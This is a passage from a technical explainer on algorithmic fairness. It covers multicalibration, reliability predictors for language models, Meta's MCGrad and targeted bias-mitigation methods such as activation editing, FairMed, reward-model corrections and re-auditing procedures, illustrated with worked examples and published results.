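Their remedy is *multicalibration*, which requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection $\mathcal{G}$. The groups can overlap, so one person may count as a woman, as someone over 60 and as a woman over 60. In its exact form, the condition is

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=v,\, g) = v \quad \text{for every group } g \text{ in } \mathcal{G} \text{ and every score } v$$

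No real score meets this exactly, so the definition needs a tolerance. Detommaso and colleagues take the squared difference between the score and the observed frequency at each score value, and average it over the group:

$$K(g) = \sum_v P(S=v \mid g)\,\big[v - P(Y=1 \mid S=v,\, g)\big]^2$$

They then require $K(g)$ to be below $\alpha / P(g)$, where $P(g)$ is the group's share of all cases. The tolerance therefore grows as the group shrinks, a weakness shared by the weighted gap of Kearns and colleagues. With $\alpha = 0.001$, a group that makes up half the cases can have a typical error of about 4 percentage points, while a group that makes up 1% can have a typical error of about 32 points. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead hold every listed group to the same tolerance but list only groups above a minimum size, so smaller groups get no guarantee of their own.

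*Multiaccuracy* is a weaker condition. It requires only that the average score in each group equals the group's overall frequency:

$$E[S \mid g] = P(Y=1 \mid g) \quad \text{for every group } g \text{ in } \mathcal{G}$$

Suppose everyone in a group has a 50% chance of repaying a loan, and a lender gives a random half of them a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0. The average score matches the group's expected repayment rate, so the scores are multiaccurate for that group, but every individual score is off by 0.5. Multicalibration rules this out because it requires people in the group with a score of 1 to almost always repay, and only about half of them would.

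Multiaccuracy is much easier to achieve than multicalibration, since an ordinary regression that includes the groups as variables comes close. It can also be useful by itself. In *Multiaccuracy*, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) corrected standard prediction models, including one that guesses gender from photographs. The correction program did not receive minority status as an input, but accuracy still improved for minority groups because other features were correlated with that status.

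In *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) study an intermediate option, in which scores are multiaccurate for every group and calibrated over the population as a whole. This is about as hard to achieve as multiaccuracy alone and has some of the theoretical benefits of multicalibration, but within a group, errors at high scores can still cancel errors at low ones.

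### The correction loop

Multicalibration comes with a procedure for achieving it. In the version that Detommaso and colleagues describe, it works as follows:

1. Round all scores to a grid, such as 0.1, 0.2 and so on, so that many cases share each score.
2. For every listed group and every score, compare the score with the share of those cases in which the event happened.
3. Find the combination of group and score with the largest error, measured as its share of all cases times the squared gap.
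4. Shift the scores of those cases by the size of the gap, and round again.
5. Repeat until every listed group is within the tolerance.

The repetition is necessary because the groups overlap. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about pensions, and a program scores each answer by how likely it is to be right. The program gives 600 answers a score of 0.8, and 480 of them are right, so the score is calibrated overall. The listed groups are all users, women, and people aged 60 or over. Answers to people aged 60 or over are right 80% of the time, but answers to women are right only 60% of the time. The table shows the scores after each round.

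| | Women under 60 | Women 60 or over | Men 60 or over | Men under 60 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | |
| Share right | 50% | 70% | 90% | 90% | |
| Original score | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.160 |
| After round 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.147 |
| After round 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.140 |
| After round 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.138 |
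| After round 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.137 |

Round 1 lowers the scores for women to 0.6, which is correct for women as a group. But the scores for older people, which were correct before, are now too low. Older women have a score of 0.6, but 70% of their answers are right, and older men still have 0.8, but 90% of theirs are right. Round 2 raises everyone still at 0.8, and round 3 raises the older people at 0.6, who are all women. Only younger women are left at 0.6, and 50% of their answers are right, so round 4 lowers them to 0.5.

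Each shift reduces the average squared error by the share of cases it moves times the square of the gap. In round 1, a third of the cases move by 0.2, so the error falls by about 0.013. The loop shifts scores only while some gap is still large, and the error can't go below zero, so the loop must end after a limited number of rounds. Rounding can add a little error back, but not enough to keep the loop going. Detommaso and colleagues give a limit of $4/\alpha^2$ rounds, which is 400 for a tolerance of 0.1.

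This also explains why multicalibration reduces accuracy little or not at all. Equalising false positive rates made the predictions worse in Kearns and colleagues' game between a learner and an auditor, whereas each correction here improves them, at least on the data the loop uses. But finding the worst group in a very large collection is as hard here as in their audit, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that it comes down to the same learning problem.

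In the example, older women got the right score only by luck, because nobody had listed them as a group. The guarantee covers only listed groups, and with other patterns of overlap, the score for older women would still have been wrong.

### Reliability predictors for language models

A *reliability predictor* estimates the probability that a language model's answer is correct, or that it is safe. The developer can then add a warning to a doubtful answer or withhold it. Detommaso and colleagues applied multicalibration to this task in 2024. They grouped questions by similarity of meaning, or by having a language model answer yes or no about each one, such as whether it required high-school knowledge.

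On all six sets of questions in their tests, the basic loop had a larger squared error than a single correction applied to all answers, because it fitted noise in small regions. A revised loop works on wider ranges of scores and stops when the error on separate data no longer falls, or when the next region is too small. Its squared error was lower than the single correction's on five of the six sets, but by no more than about 0.005. A correction that needs less computation and targets only each group's average error had about the same squared error as the revised loop. The revised loop had lower calibration error in all 16 subject areas of one benchmark, mostly by a small amount.

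In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (October 2026) got larger gains by adding a different kind of group. They predicted whether answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, were correct on four benchmarks. To get the starting score, they showed the model each question with its own answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and used the probability it assigned to "True" relative to "False".

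The study used two kinds of groups. For the first, software sorted the questions into between 27 and 42 overlapping topics per benchmark. For the second, another language model read Qwen3-8B's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether the reasoning expressed uncertainty, seriously considered two answers or corrected an earlier claim. None of these groups is demographic, so the study gives no evidence about whether the scores are equally reliable for, say, women and men. The same loop could use such groups if the developer knew which users belonged to them.

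The chain of thought helps because errors within a topic can cancel out. After a correction by topic alone, 87 answers about computer security had scores between 0.7 and 0.8. Their average score was 0.76 and 75% were right, which looks well calibrated. But where the model had seriously considered several answers, only 17 of 34 were right, compared with 48 of the other 53. Fedorova and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, so the typical difference is probably smaller.

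The table shows the average squared error (Brier score) on answers not used for the correction. Lower values are better. The last row is the error from giving every answer the benchmark's average accuracy as its score, which follows from the published accuracy figures.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One correction for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
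| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By chain of thought | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By topic and chain of thought | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Same score for every answer | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |

Adding the chain of thought to the topics reduced the error by 4.5–15.0%. Most of the total improvement came from the single correction for all answers. But the last row shows that on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, this correction did hardly better than giving every answer the same score, so the original scores contained almost no usable information about which answers were right. On those benchmarks, nearly all the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones came from the groups.

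The guarantee for individual topics is less impressive. Adding the chain of thought made no consistent difference to the worst topic's calibration error. On PopQA, that error was still 0.096, a typical gap of about 31 points between the score and the share of right answers. Some of that error is noise, because the smallest topics had few answers. In a similar test on detecting unsafe responses, the version with the lowest overall error raised the worst topic's error from 0.068 to 0.106, though this could also be chance.

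A correction fitted on one set of questions can increase the error on another. The researchers fitted corrections on MMLU, where the model is right 83% of the time, and applied them to PopQA, where it is right 21% of the time. Correcting by topic increased the error from 0.382 to 0.468. Correcting by chain of thought reduced it to 0.245, probably because an expression of doubt means much the same thing in any subject. That is still about twice the error of a correction fitted on PopQA.

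### MCGrad

All the methods so far require someone to list the groups, but Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report in *MCGRAD* that engineers at Meta often struggled to say which groups needed protection. Meta's method, MCGrad, requires only a list of features such as age and country, so an engineer doesn't have to define a group such as "adults in the US".

MCGrad then builds decision trees, which divide cases by simple splits, for example at age 50 and at a score of 0.7. The current score is one of the inputs, so the trees can find a region such as "over 50, in Brazil, with a score above 0.7" and correct the scores there. Because the corrections change the scores, MCGrad builds another set of trees using the new scores, and repeats this until the error on separate data stops falling. If even the first round doesn't reduce that error, MCGrad leaves the original scores unchanged.

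Meta uses MCGrad in hundreds of models, which together produce more than a million corrected predictions per second. On one platform, Meta ran live tests comparing it with Platt scaling, a standard method that applies one correction to all scores. MCGrad did significantly better for 24 of 27 models, and Meta deployed it for those 24. On a second platform, it reduced prediction error for 88.7% of about 120 models, with a median reduction of 1.4%. In a later round with 65 models, it reduced error for 80.3%, but in the worst tenth the error rose by at least 1.75%. Tax and colleagues investigated some of the failures on this platform and found that most came from mistakes in how engineers had set up the data.

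These results show that multicalibration is practical at very large scale. They provide little evidence about fairness, because the published production figures report overall performance without breaking it down by group.

The evidence on groups comes from 11 public datasets on subjects such as income, credit and medical visits. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) introduced the error measure used in these tests, which is based on the group with the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration. An error of a given size counts about ten times as much in a group that is 100 times larger. For groups defined in advance by attributes such as race, gender and age, MCGrad reduced this measure by 54% on average. A rival method that was given these groups directly reduced it by 51%, and ordinary calibration reduced it by 16%.

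MCGrad doesn't fully answer Kong's objection that someone has to choose the groups, because someone still has to choose the features. If disability is not among them and nothing else in the data is correlated with it, MCGrad can't find an error that affects disabled people. The researchers tested it only on yes-or-no outcomes, and not on text.

### Better scores for the same answers

Correcting a score makes it more accurate but doesn't improve the answer. In the pension example, women still get a right answer 60% of the time and men 90%. Getting better answers for women would require changing the model itself.

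The correction can even make the treatment of the two groups less equal. Suppose the chatbot shows an answer only if its score is at least 0.8, and otherwise tells the user to phone an adviser. Before the correction, everyone got an answer. Afterwards, only the men do. The women no longer see 80 wrong answers, but they also lose 120 right ones, while the men still get all 360 of their right answers. The scores are calibrated for every listed group, but the true positive rate is 100% for men and zero for women.

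Something similar could happen to people who use a chatbot in a language it handles less well. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of models' confidence in African languages, cites earlier work finding that answering only when confident can widen accuracy gaps between groups. It also measures the share of questions a model could answer in each African language without making more errors than it does in English.

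Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that unequal error rates are not necessarily a sign of discrimination. They imagine accurate forecasts of an 80% chance of rain every day in one city and 20% in another. The mayor of the first city complains that the forecast was too gloomy about her sunny days, but nobody could have known in advance which days those would be. More generally, calibration and equal error rates can't both hold when the event is more common in one group, except in special cases such as perfect prediction. This defence is convincing for weather but weaker for a chatbot, because a developer can work to reduce wrong answers to women, and a well-calibrated score may take away the pressure to do so.

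Small groups are a problem for the loop as well as for the audit. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a number of labelled cases that they prove is sufficient. That number grows slowly with the number of groups but quickly as the smallest group shrinks. Reducing the smallest group from 10% of the population to 1% multiplies that number by about 32.

The loop also adjusts scores to match the labels, even when the labels are wrong. Suppose 60% of the women who apply for a job would do it well, but prejudiced managers record only 45% of them as good performers. A score that averages 0.6 for these women would look 15 points too high, and the loop would lower it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call unfair data the most important aspect of fairness that multicalibration does not address. The risk is fairly small when the label is whether a trivia answer matches a reference, but in hiring, the managers'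 records may be the employer's only labels.

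## Targeted mitigation: changing the model where bias was found

To improve a model's answers and not just its scores, a developer has to change the model or its instructions. *Targeted mitigation* is a correction aimed at the attribute, subgroup or task where an audit found a disparity. It can fail just because the developer chose the wrong target.

Suppose a model shortlists 50% of White men, White women and Black men but only 30% of Black women, with equal numbers of applicants in each subgroup. Overall, it shortlists 40% of women and 50% of men, so an audit of gender alone finds a 10-point gap. The table shows two ways to close it.

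| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Raise all women by 10 points | 50% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Raise only Black women by 20 points | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Raising the rate for all women by the same amount closes the average gender gap but still leaves Black women 20 points behind White women, who now do better than men. The interaction between race and gender therefore stays at −20 points. Raising the rate only for Black women removes the gender gap, the racial gap and the interaction.

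A developer can also make the opposite mistake of treating an additive disparity as specific to one intersectional group. In the shortlist from the section on interaction, the rates were 60% for White men, 50% for White women and Black men, and 40% for Black women. If the developer raises only Black women's rate to 60%, White women and Black men stay at 50%. Men, women, Black applicants and White applicants then all average 55%, so an audit of single attributes would find no disparity. Developers could easily make this mistake if they rely on the single-attribute rule that Rahul and colleagues criticise.

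### Adjusting decisions by identity

The quickest way to raise the selection rate for Black women is to add points to their scores or lower their cut-off. This is legally risky in American hiring. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or use different cut-offs, because of race or sex. A model's rating of a résumé may not count as such a test, but selecting people by race or sex still conflicts with the law's general ban on discrimination.

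Adjusting scores by group also requires the employer to know each applicant's identity, which many applicants don't report, and it leaves the cause of the bias in place. Suppose the model gives too little credit for leading a Black women's professional association. Extra points for all Black women would raise the scores of many applicants the model had rated correctly, and would undercompensate some it had marked down. If the developer instead removes the model's reaction to the association, scores change only for the applicants that reaction affected, and the same rule applies to everyone.

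### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest mitigation to try is an instruction telling the model to ignore identity. The developer places it before the résumé and repeats the audit. This requires no access to the model's internals.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, from a one-line legal reminder to a long statement on equal opportunity. They took real IT résumés and changed the names and pronouns. With a simple prompt, the instructions seemed to work, and the gaps in interview rates were close to zero.

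They then added realistic details such as the company's name, its location and text from its careers page. With Meta's details and the same instructions, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, but returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For that last test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone.) Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. Deleting the passages on diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

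The instructions may have had less effect in the simple test than the small gaps suggest. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in that test, compared with 40% in the realistic one, and when a model accepts nearly everyone, a moderate preference changes few decisions.

Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reveal whether an instruction has worked. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's identity, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. For example, it accepted a Black woman partly for her "20 years of progressively responsible IT experience" and rejected a White man with the same résumé partly for his lack of experience at modern technology companies.

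An instruction against bias can also push a model further in the direction it already leans. *Fairness Mediator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-2-Chat 7B on BBQ's ambiguous questions about disability, where a score of zero is balanced. The model scored −1.7%, meaning that slightly more of its mistakes contradicted stereotypes than matched them. A standard instruction against bias moved the score to −9.3%. A developer therefore needs to know the direction of a bias before writing an instruction against it. As earlier sections described, instructions have also changed some features of a model's explanations but not others, and have increased bias in a few models.

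### Editing activations

A more direct approach changes the model's internal calculations. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, and updates the list layer by layer. Differences between "male" and "female" texts often lie roughly along one direction in these lists. Karvonen and Marks remove that difference as follows:

1. They run the model on invented decision cases that differ in race or gender, and average the activations for each group.
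2. They subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual spread and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction $u$.
3. They calculate how far along $u$ each group's average lies and take the midpoint, $b$.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, they move every activation to that midpoint in every layer:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Here $v$ is the original activation and $v \cdot u$ is its position along the direction. If the male average is 3 and the female average is 1, the midpoint is 2. Résumés at 3.4 and 0.8 both move to 2, and everything at right angles to the direction stays the same. Karvonen and Marks do this for race and gender together. Moving the activations to zero would be simpler, but it severely damaged the Gemma-3 models.

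In four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all of them. It also worked when the résumé had no name but mentioned an alumni network, a case where deleting names would not have helped. Models had favoured candidates affiliated with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory, and the edit removed most of that preference.

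The table shows the other changes. MMLU is a broad exam of knowledge and problem solving, and the acceptance rates come from the realistic test.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

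Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but this doesn't fully explain the change in Gemma-3 12B. If the two racial groups are the same size, closing the 11-point gap by raising the lower group's rate would raise the overall rate by 5.5 points. Closing a gender gap of the same size as well would bring the increase to at most 11 points, but the rate rose by 13.5. The edit therefore also made this model more lenient overall, and an employer would have to reset its standard for acceptance.

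The experiments cover two racial groups and two genders, but measure race and gender gaps separately, so they don't show whether the edit would help with the 30% rate for Black women in the first table. If the model identifies Black women by combining its race and gender directions, moving both to their midpoints should remove the disparity. If it has a separate feature for Black women, some of the disparity could remain. Karvonen and Marks suggest that future methods could remove several directions at once.

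### FairMed's prober and neutraliser

FairMed, the method that Xiao and colleagues propose, goes further and makes the model's associations equal across several groups at once. It has two parts. The *prober* estimates which groups the model associates with a concept such as violence, and the *neutraliser* changes the activations until the estimate is the same for every group. For religion, it works like this:

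1. ChatGPT lists up to 100 stereotyped concepts and writes ten sentences for each that end in the name of a group. The researchers cut off the last word, leaving prompts such as "The violence was carried out by a".
2. The language model reads each prompt. The researchers record its activations in every layer and the probability it gives to "Muslim", "Christian" and so on as the next word.
3. For each layer, they train a small network to predict those probabilities from the activations. This network is the prober.
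4. They select the layers where the prober predicts best, nine in the smaller models.
5. When someone asks a question, the neutraliser adjusts the activations in those layers in up to 20 small steps. Each step moves the prober's prediction closer to equal probabilities, and the process stops once it is close enough or reaches a set limit.

The table gives BBQ's bias score, as a percentage, for Llama-2-Chat 7B on ambiguous questions. The third column shows results for *counterfactual data augmentation*. This method copies training sentences with the identity words swapped, so that "he is a doctor" is paired with "she is a doctor", and trains the model further on both.

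| Attribute | No correction | Instruction | Counterfactual training | FairMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 11.9 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Religion | 9.7 | 12.0 | 2.6 | −1.3 |
| Economic status | 7.6 | 3.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Physical appearance | 4.8 | −4.1 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| Gender | 0.8 | −1.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

Across nine attributes, FairMed reduced the size of this score by 80% on average. It left MMLU scores unchanged, while counterfactual training lowered them by 1.8% on average across four models. Preparing FairMed for a 13-billion-parameter model took about two minutes, compared with 15 hours for counterfactual training, but the model took three times as long to answer each question with FairMed as without it.

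A bias score near zero is weaker evidence of fairness if the model is guessing. Choosing randomly among three answers would give a bias score of about zero and an accuracy of 33%. In tests of different correction strengths, Llama-2-Chat 7B with FairMed answered at most 37.7% of the age questions correctly. FairMed also lowered BBQ accuracy by 3.6%. Xiao and colleagues traced this partly to overcorrection, where the model avoided stereotypical answers even when the story made them correct. Equalizing associations is the wrong goal whenever a real difference matters to the answer, as in the questions about US law discussed earlier.

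### Editing weights, and what happens elsewhere

A *weight edit* changes the model's stored parameters once, whereas an activation edit has to run every time the model answers. BiasEdit, one weight-editing method, uses small editor networks to calculate the change. These networks are trained to make the model give equal probability to a stereotyped sentence and one that contradicts the stereotype, while keeping its predictions for an unrelated sentence the same.

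Any of these corrections can cause a *spillover*, a change in bias or ability on a dimension the developer did not target. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, looked for spillovers in 160 interventions. They applied four methods to ten models, targeting gender, race, religion and profession bias in turn, and measured all four types of bias each time. The methods were an instruction, BiasEdit, and two activation edits that differ in the number of layers they change.

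For the measurements, they used StereoSet, a benchmark in which a model compares three continuations of a sentence. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", for example, the stereotyped continuation is "He doesn't speak English", the opposite one is "He went to college and is a teacher", and the unrelated one is "Dogs have funny tails". Let $L$ be the percentage of items on which the model gives one of the two meaningful continuations a higher probability than the unrelated one, and $S$ the percentage on which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite. The combined score is

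$$\text{ICAT} = L \times \frac{\min(S,\ 100-S)}{50}$$

A coherent model with no preference scores 100.

The intervention significantly improved this score on its own target in 33 of 160 cases (20.6%). It significantly worsened the score in 31.5% of the 480 evaluations on untargeted dimensions. Some untargeted dimensions also improved, but the average changes were mostly negative. For example, interventions against racial bias lowered the race score by 1.7 points and the profession score by 3.2.

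A fall in this score doesn't necessarily mean more bias. A model with $L = 90$ and $S = 60$ scores 72, and so does one with $L = 80$ and $S = 55$, which is less biased but also less coherent. If an edit moved the first model to $S = 55$ but pushed $L$ below 80, the study would count it as harmful even though it reduced bias. BiasEdit did best on stereotype preference alone, lowering it on the target in 72.5% of runs, compared with 35% to 45% for the other methods. However, BiasEdit's editors seem to have been trained on many of the StereoSet items later used to test them, which gives it an advantage.

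The models are also old and small (one to seven billion parameters), and the smaller ones generally lost more coherence. Both activation edits set the activation's component along the bias direction to zero, the approach that damaged the Gemma-3 models in Karvonen and Marks's tests. Moving it to the midpoint instead might have done less harm. Comparing these edits with one along a random direction would also help show how much damage comes from disturbing the model at all.

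StereoSet has serious faults. Critics have found spelling and grammar errors, and items whose supposed stereotype is harmless or unclear. Only 78 items concern religion, so one changed answer moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points. Chand and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain why religion showed the largest spillovers. The 31.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often corrections harm current models, but the study still shows why a developer should test attributes other than the one a correction targets.

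### Finding the source in training

A developer who trains the model can look for the stage that introduced the bias. In a common form of training, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model then generates answers to many prompts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A biased reward model can therefore pass its bias on to the language model.

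Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, built a benchmark to test reward models on their own. They took 2,000 papers from each of eight academic fields and had eight reward models score each paper's real abstract as a response to a request for an abstract. Since experts wrote all the abstracts, a fair model should give each field about the same average score. But in every model, the averages differed significantly for at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields.

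This shows how to test a reward model on material that differs between groups, but it isn't evidence of racial or gender bias. Abstracts in economics and physics differ in style and length, and possibly in how well they answer the request, so equal scores may not be the right standard. Song and colleagues conclude that better reward models are also fairer, because the two highest-ranked models had the smallest gaps relative to their average scores. But by another of their measures, which accounts for variation within each field, the top-ranked model had the second-clearest differences between fields.

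Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, tested for race and gender bias more directly. They gave a reward model the same answer under two versions of a prompt, for example one from a Black user and one from a White user. The model scored the answer higher with the White version in 69% of comparisons and with the male version in 74%.

Most of that preference has no effect on training. GRPO, the training method, compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so adding the same amount to every score under the White prompt changes nothing. But the reward model also gave an answer a higher score when the language model had written it for the user in the prompt. Moving an answer from the Black to the White prompt raised its score by 0.33 if the language model had written it for the White prompt, and by 0.15 if it had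 written it for the Black one. That difference rewards the language model for tailoring its answers to race even when race is irrelevant, and an audit that measured only the average preference would miss it.

### Rewarding equal answers

Demir and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with this reward model. They first trained it on 10,000 prompts that mention no people, so that it would start out nearly unbiased. Ordinary reward training made its answers more helpful but also more dependent on race and gender.

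They tried four corrections that use pairs of prompts. In the most successful, let $x$ and $x'$ be the prompts for a woman and a man, and $y$ and $y'$ the model's answers to them. A simple program, $\tau$, swaps the identity words in an answer. With $\bar r$ for the average reward, training penalises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\bar r(x,y)-\bar r(x,\tau(y'))\big]^2+\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\bar r(x',y')-\bar r(x',\tau(y))\big]^2$$

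The first bracket compares the scores of the answers written for the man and those written for the woman when both are addressed to her. The second compares them when both are addressed to him. Because both scores in a bracket come from the same prompt, a general preference for male prompts cancels out.

Three language models acting as judges rated this version's open-ended answers the most consistent, and it was about as helpful as a model trained the ordinary way. But all four corrections only slowed the growth of the bias, and the model ended with a larger gap in yes-or-no decisions than it had at the start.

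One of the less successful corrections made the model give nearly the same next-word predictions for both prompts. The correction worked well on yes-or-no decisions, so an audit of decisions alone would have missed that it worked much worse on open-ended answers, where the model inserted short remarks about the user's identity.

The researchers applied the corrections only to pairs where identity should make no difference, about two-thirds of their 2,582 pairs. In a separate experiment, training on all kinds of pairs in this way preserved the quality of answers where identity was relevant, such as a list of notable women filmmakers. They tested one small model on two racial groups and two genders, and did not combine race with gender.

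### Weighting by group size

Another way to change training is *reweighting*, which makes mistakes on some examples count for more. In the simplest form, every group gets the same total weight. If there are four groups and Black women provide 5% of the examples, each of their examples counts five times as much as it would without reweighting.

Reweighting by group size corrects for differences in size, but the smallest groups aren't necessarily the ones a model serves worst. Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) report in *FairLLaVA* that several models that write chest X-ray reports did worse for White patients, the largest group in the data. Reweighting by size would have reduced that group's influence.

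Reweighting can also move errors from one group to another. In the simulations in *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), errors could shift to smaller groups in which the condition being predicted was more common. This shift isn't always harmful. If doctors have missed many cases in a group, its labels undercount the condition, and reweighting may bring the predictions closer to the truth.

Training on good examples of the task can also reduce bias without a special fairness method, as it did for the triage model trained on nurses' ratings.

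### Using subgroup results to decide the correction

Many papers report results by subgroup without using them to decide what to change. FairLLaVA, for example, trains a model to remove information about age, sex and race from its activations, regardless of which group is worse off. It uses the group results only for evaluation. Karvonen and Marks's edit and FairMed are similar, although FairMed adjusts the strength of its correction for each attribute.

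Other methods use measured disparities during training. *Min–max training* focuses on whichever group currently has the largest error. In *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026), it was the only method that consistently reduced disparities in generating both images and text. Balancing training errors across groups was not enough. The reduction typically came from worse results for the best-served group, so a developer also has to check whether results improved for the worst-off group.

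Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, apply the idea to reward models. Their method, FARO, measures how well the reward model predicts people's preferences in each group, and raises the penalty for gaps that exceed a tolerance. If $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $E$ for its prediction error, $C$ for the gaps beyond the tolerance and $\lambda$ for the penalties, the training problem is

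$$\min_{\phi}\ \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ E(\phi) + \lambda \cdot C(\phi)$$

This resembles Kearns and colleagues' game between a learner and an auditor. FARO can limit gaps overall or only among people who share another characteristic, such as age. The second version is a form of conditional parity, though Choi and colleagues call it counterfactual fairness.

The table shows BBQ's bias score on ambiguous questions for three small models.

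| Model | Original | FARO, overall gaps | FARO, conditional gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 8.0 |

Accuracy fell by about one point at most and sometimes rose. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties, because the original models answered the questions themselves, while in the FARO versions a newly trained reward model chose the answers. A reward model trained on the same data without penalties might also have scored better than the original models.

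FARO can in principle cover combinations such as married Asian women, though the BBQ results are overall scores. Small subgroups would be difficult for FARO too, because one term in its guarantee on the remaining gap shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's size. That term is ten times as large for a group of 10 as for a group of 1,000.

Some methods first search for the subgroups. *CIFA* (2026), on face analysis, looks for combinations of identity and conditions such as lighting, then samples rare combinations more often or gives more weight to those with the largest errors. *AIA²* (2026) infers hidden subgroups in text data without identity labels and uses a language model to write extra training examples for them. A group found this way may not correspond to any protected attribute.

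There still seems to be no published test in which researchers find an interaction like the one in the first table, correct a language model for the affected subgroup, and audit that subgroup again.

### Auditing again on fresh cases

A developer needs a second audit to check whether a correction worked, and reusing the cases from the first one would be misleading. Suppose a model treats 100 subgroups alike and shortlists half of each. With 100 cases per subgroup, the lowest observed rate for any subgroup will be around 37% by chance. If the developer then tries to correct the model for that subgroup with a change that has no effect, a new audit will probably find a rate near 50%, and the correction will look like a success. This is a realistic danger, since only about half of the interactions that Rahul and colleagues flagged in five models were significant again on new personas.

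The remedy is to run the original and corrected models on the same fresh cases. A full cycle could go like this:

1. **Audit.** Report every subgroup's rate, compare it with the additive prediction, and decide which differences the model should not make. Include the instructions and details that the employer will really use.
2. **Set cases aside.** Before changing anything, reserve cases for the second audit and keep related versions together. Demir and colleagues put all prompts from the same source into the same part of their data, so that a model could not train on the woman's version of a question and then face the man's version in the test.
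3. **Find the source.** Check whether the gap appears only with certain prompts, and if possible compare the model before and after each stage of training. Test the reward model separately.
4. **Correct.** Choose a change that matches the pattern. Use a third set of cases to choose its strength.
5. **Audit again.** Compare both versions of the model on the reserved cases. Measure the targeted subgroup, the other subgroups and attributes, general ability and the overall selection rate. Include questions where identity should affect the answer, and open-ended answers as well as decisions.
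6. **Decide.** Before seeing the results, write down how much improvement is enough and how much harm elsewhere is too much. If the correction fails, use new cases for the next attempt.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) follows much of this cycle for dialect. The researchers measured bias against African American English in six models, edited the models' activations and tested the result on 2,000 held-out pairs of texts. They also checked general ability, fluency in standard English and whether the edited models exaggerated the dialect. Text from the edited models seemed exaggerated in 5% of pairs, compared with 35% for text from the unedited models.

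The second audit needs at least as many cases as the first. If the developer also checks 20 comparisons for new 5-point gaps and applies a Bonferroni correction, each subgroup needs about 3,000 independent cases, up from the earlier figure of 1,570.

The reserved cases also become a less reliable test as they are reused. A developer who tries ten corrections and keeps the one with the best result has partly fitted the model to those cases, even without training on them. The chosen correction needs a final test on cases that played no part in selecting it, and a new version of the model or the prompt needs another audit.
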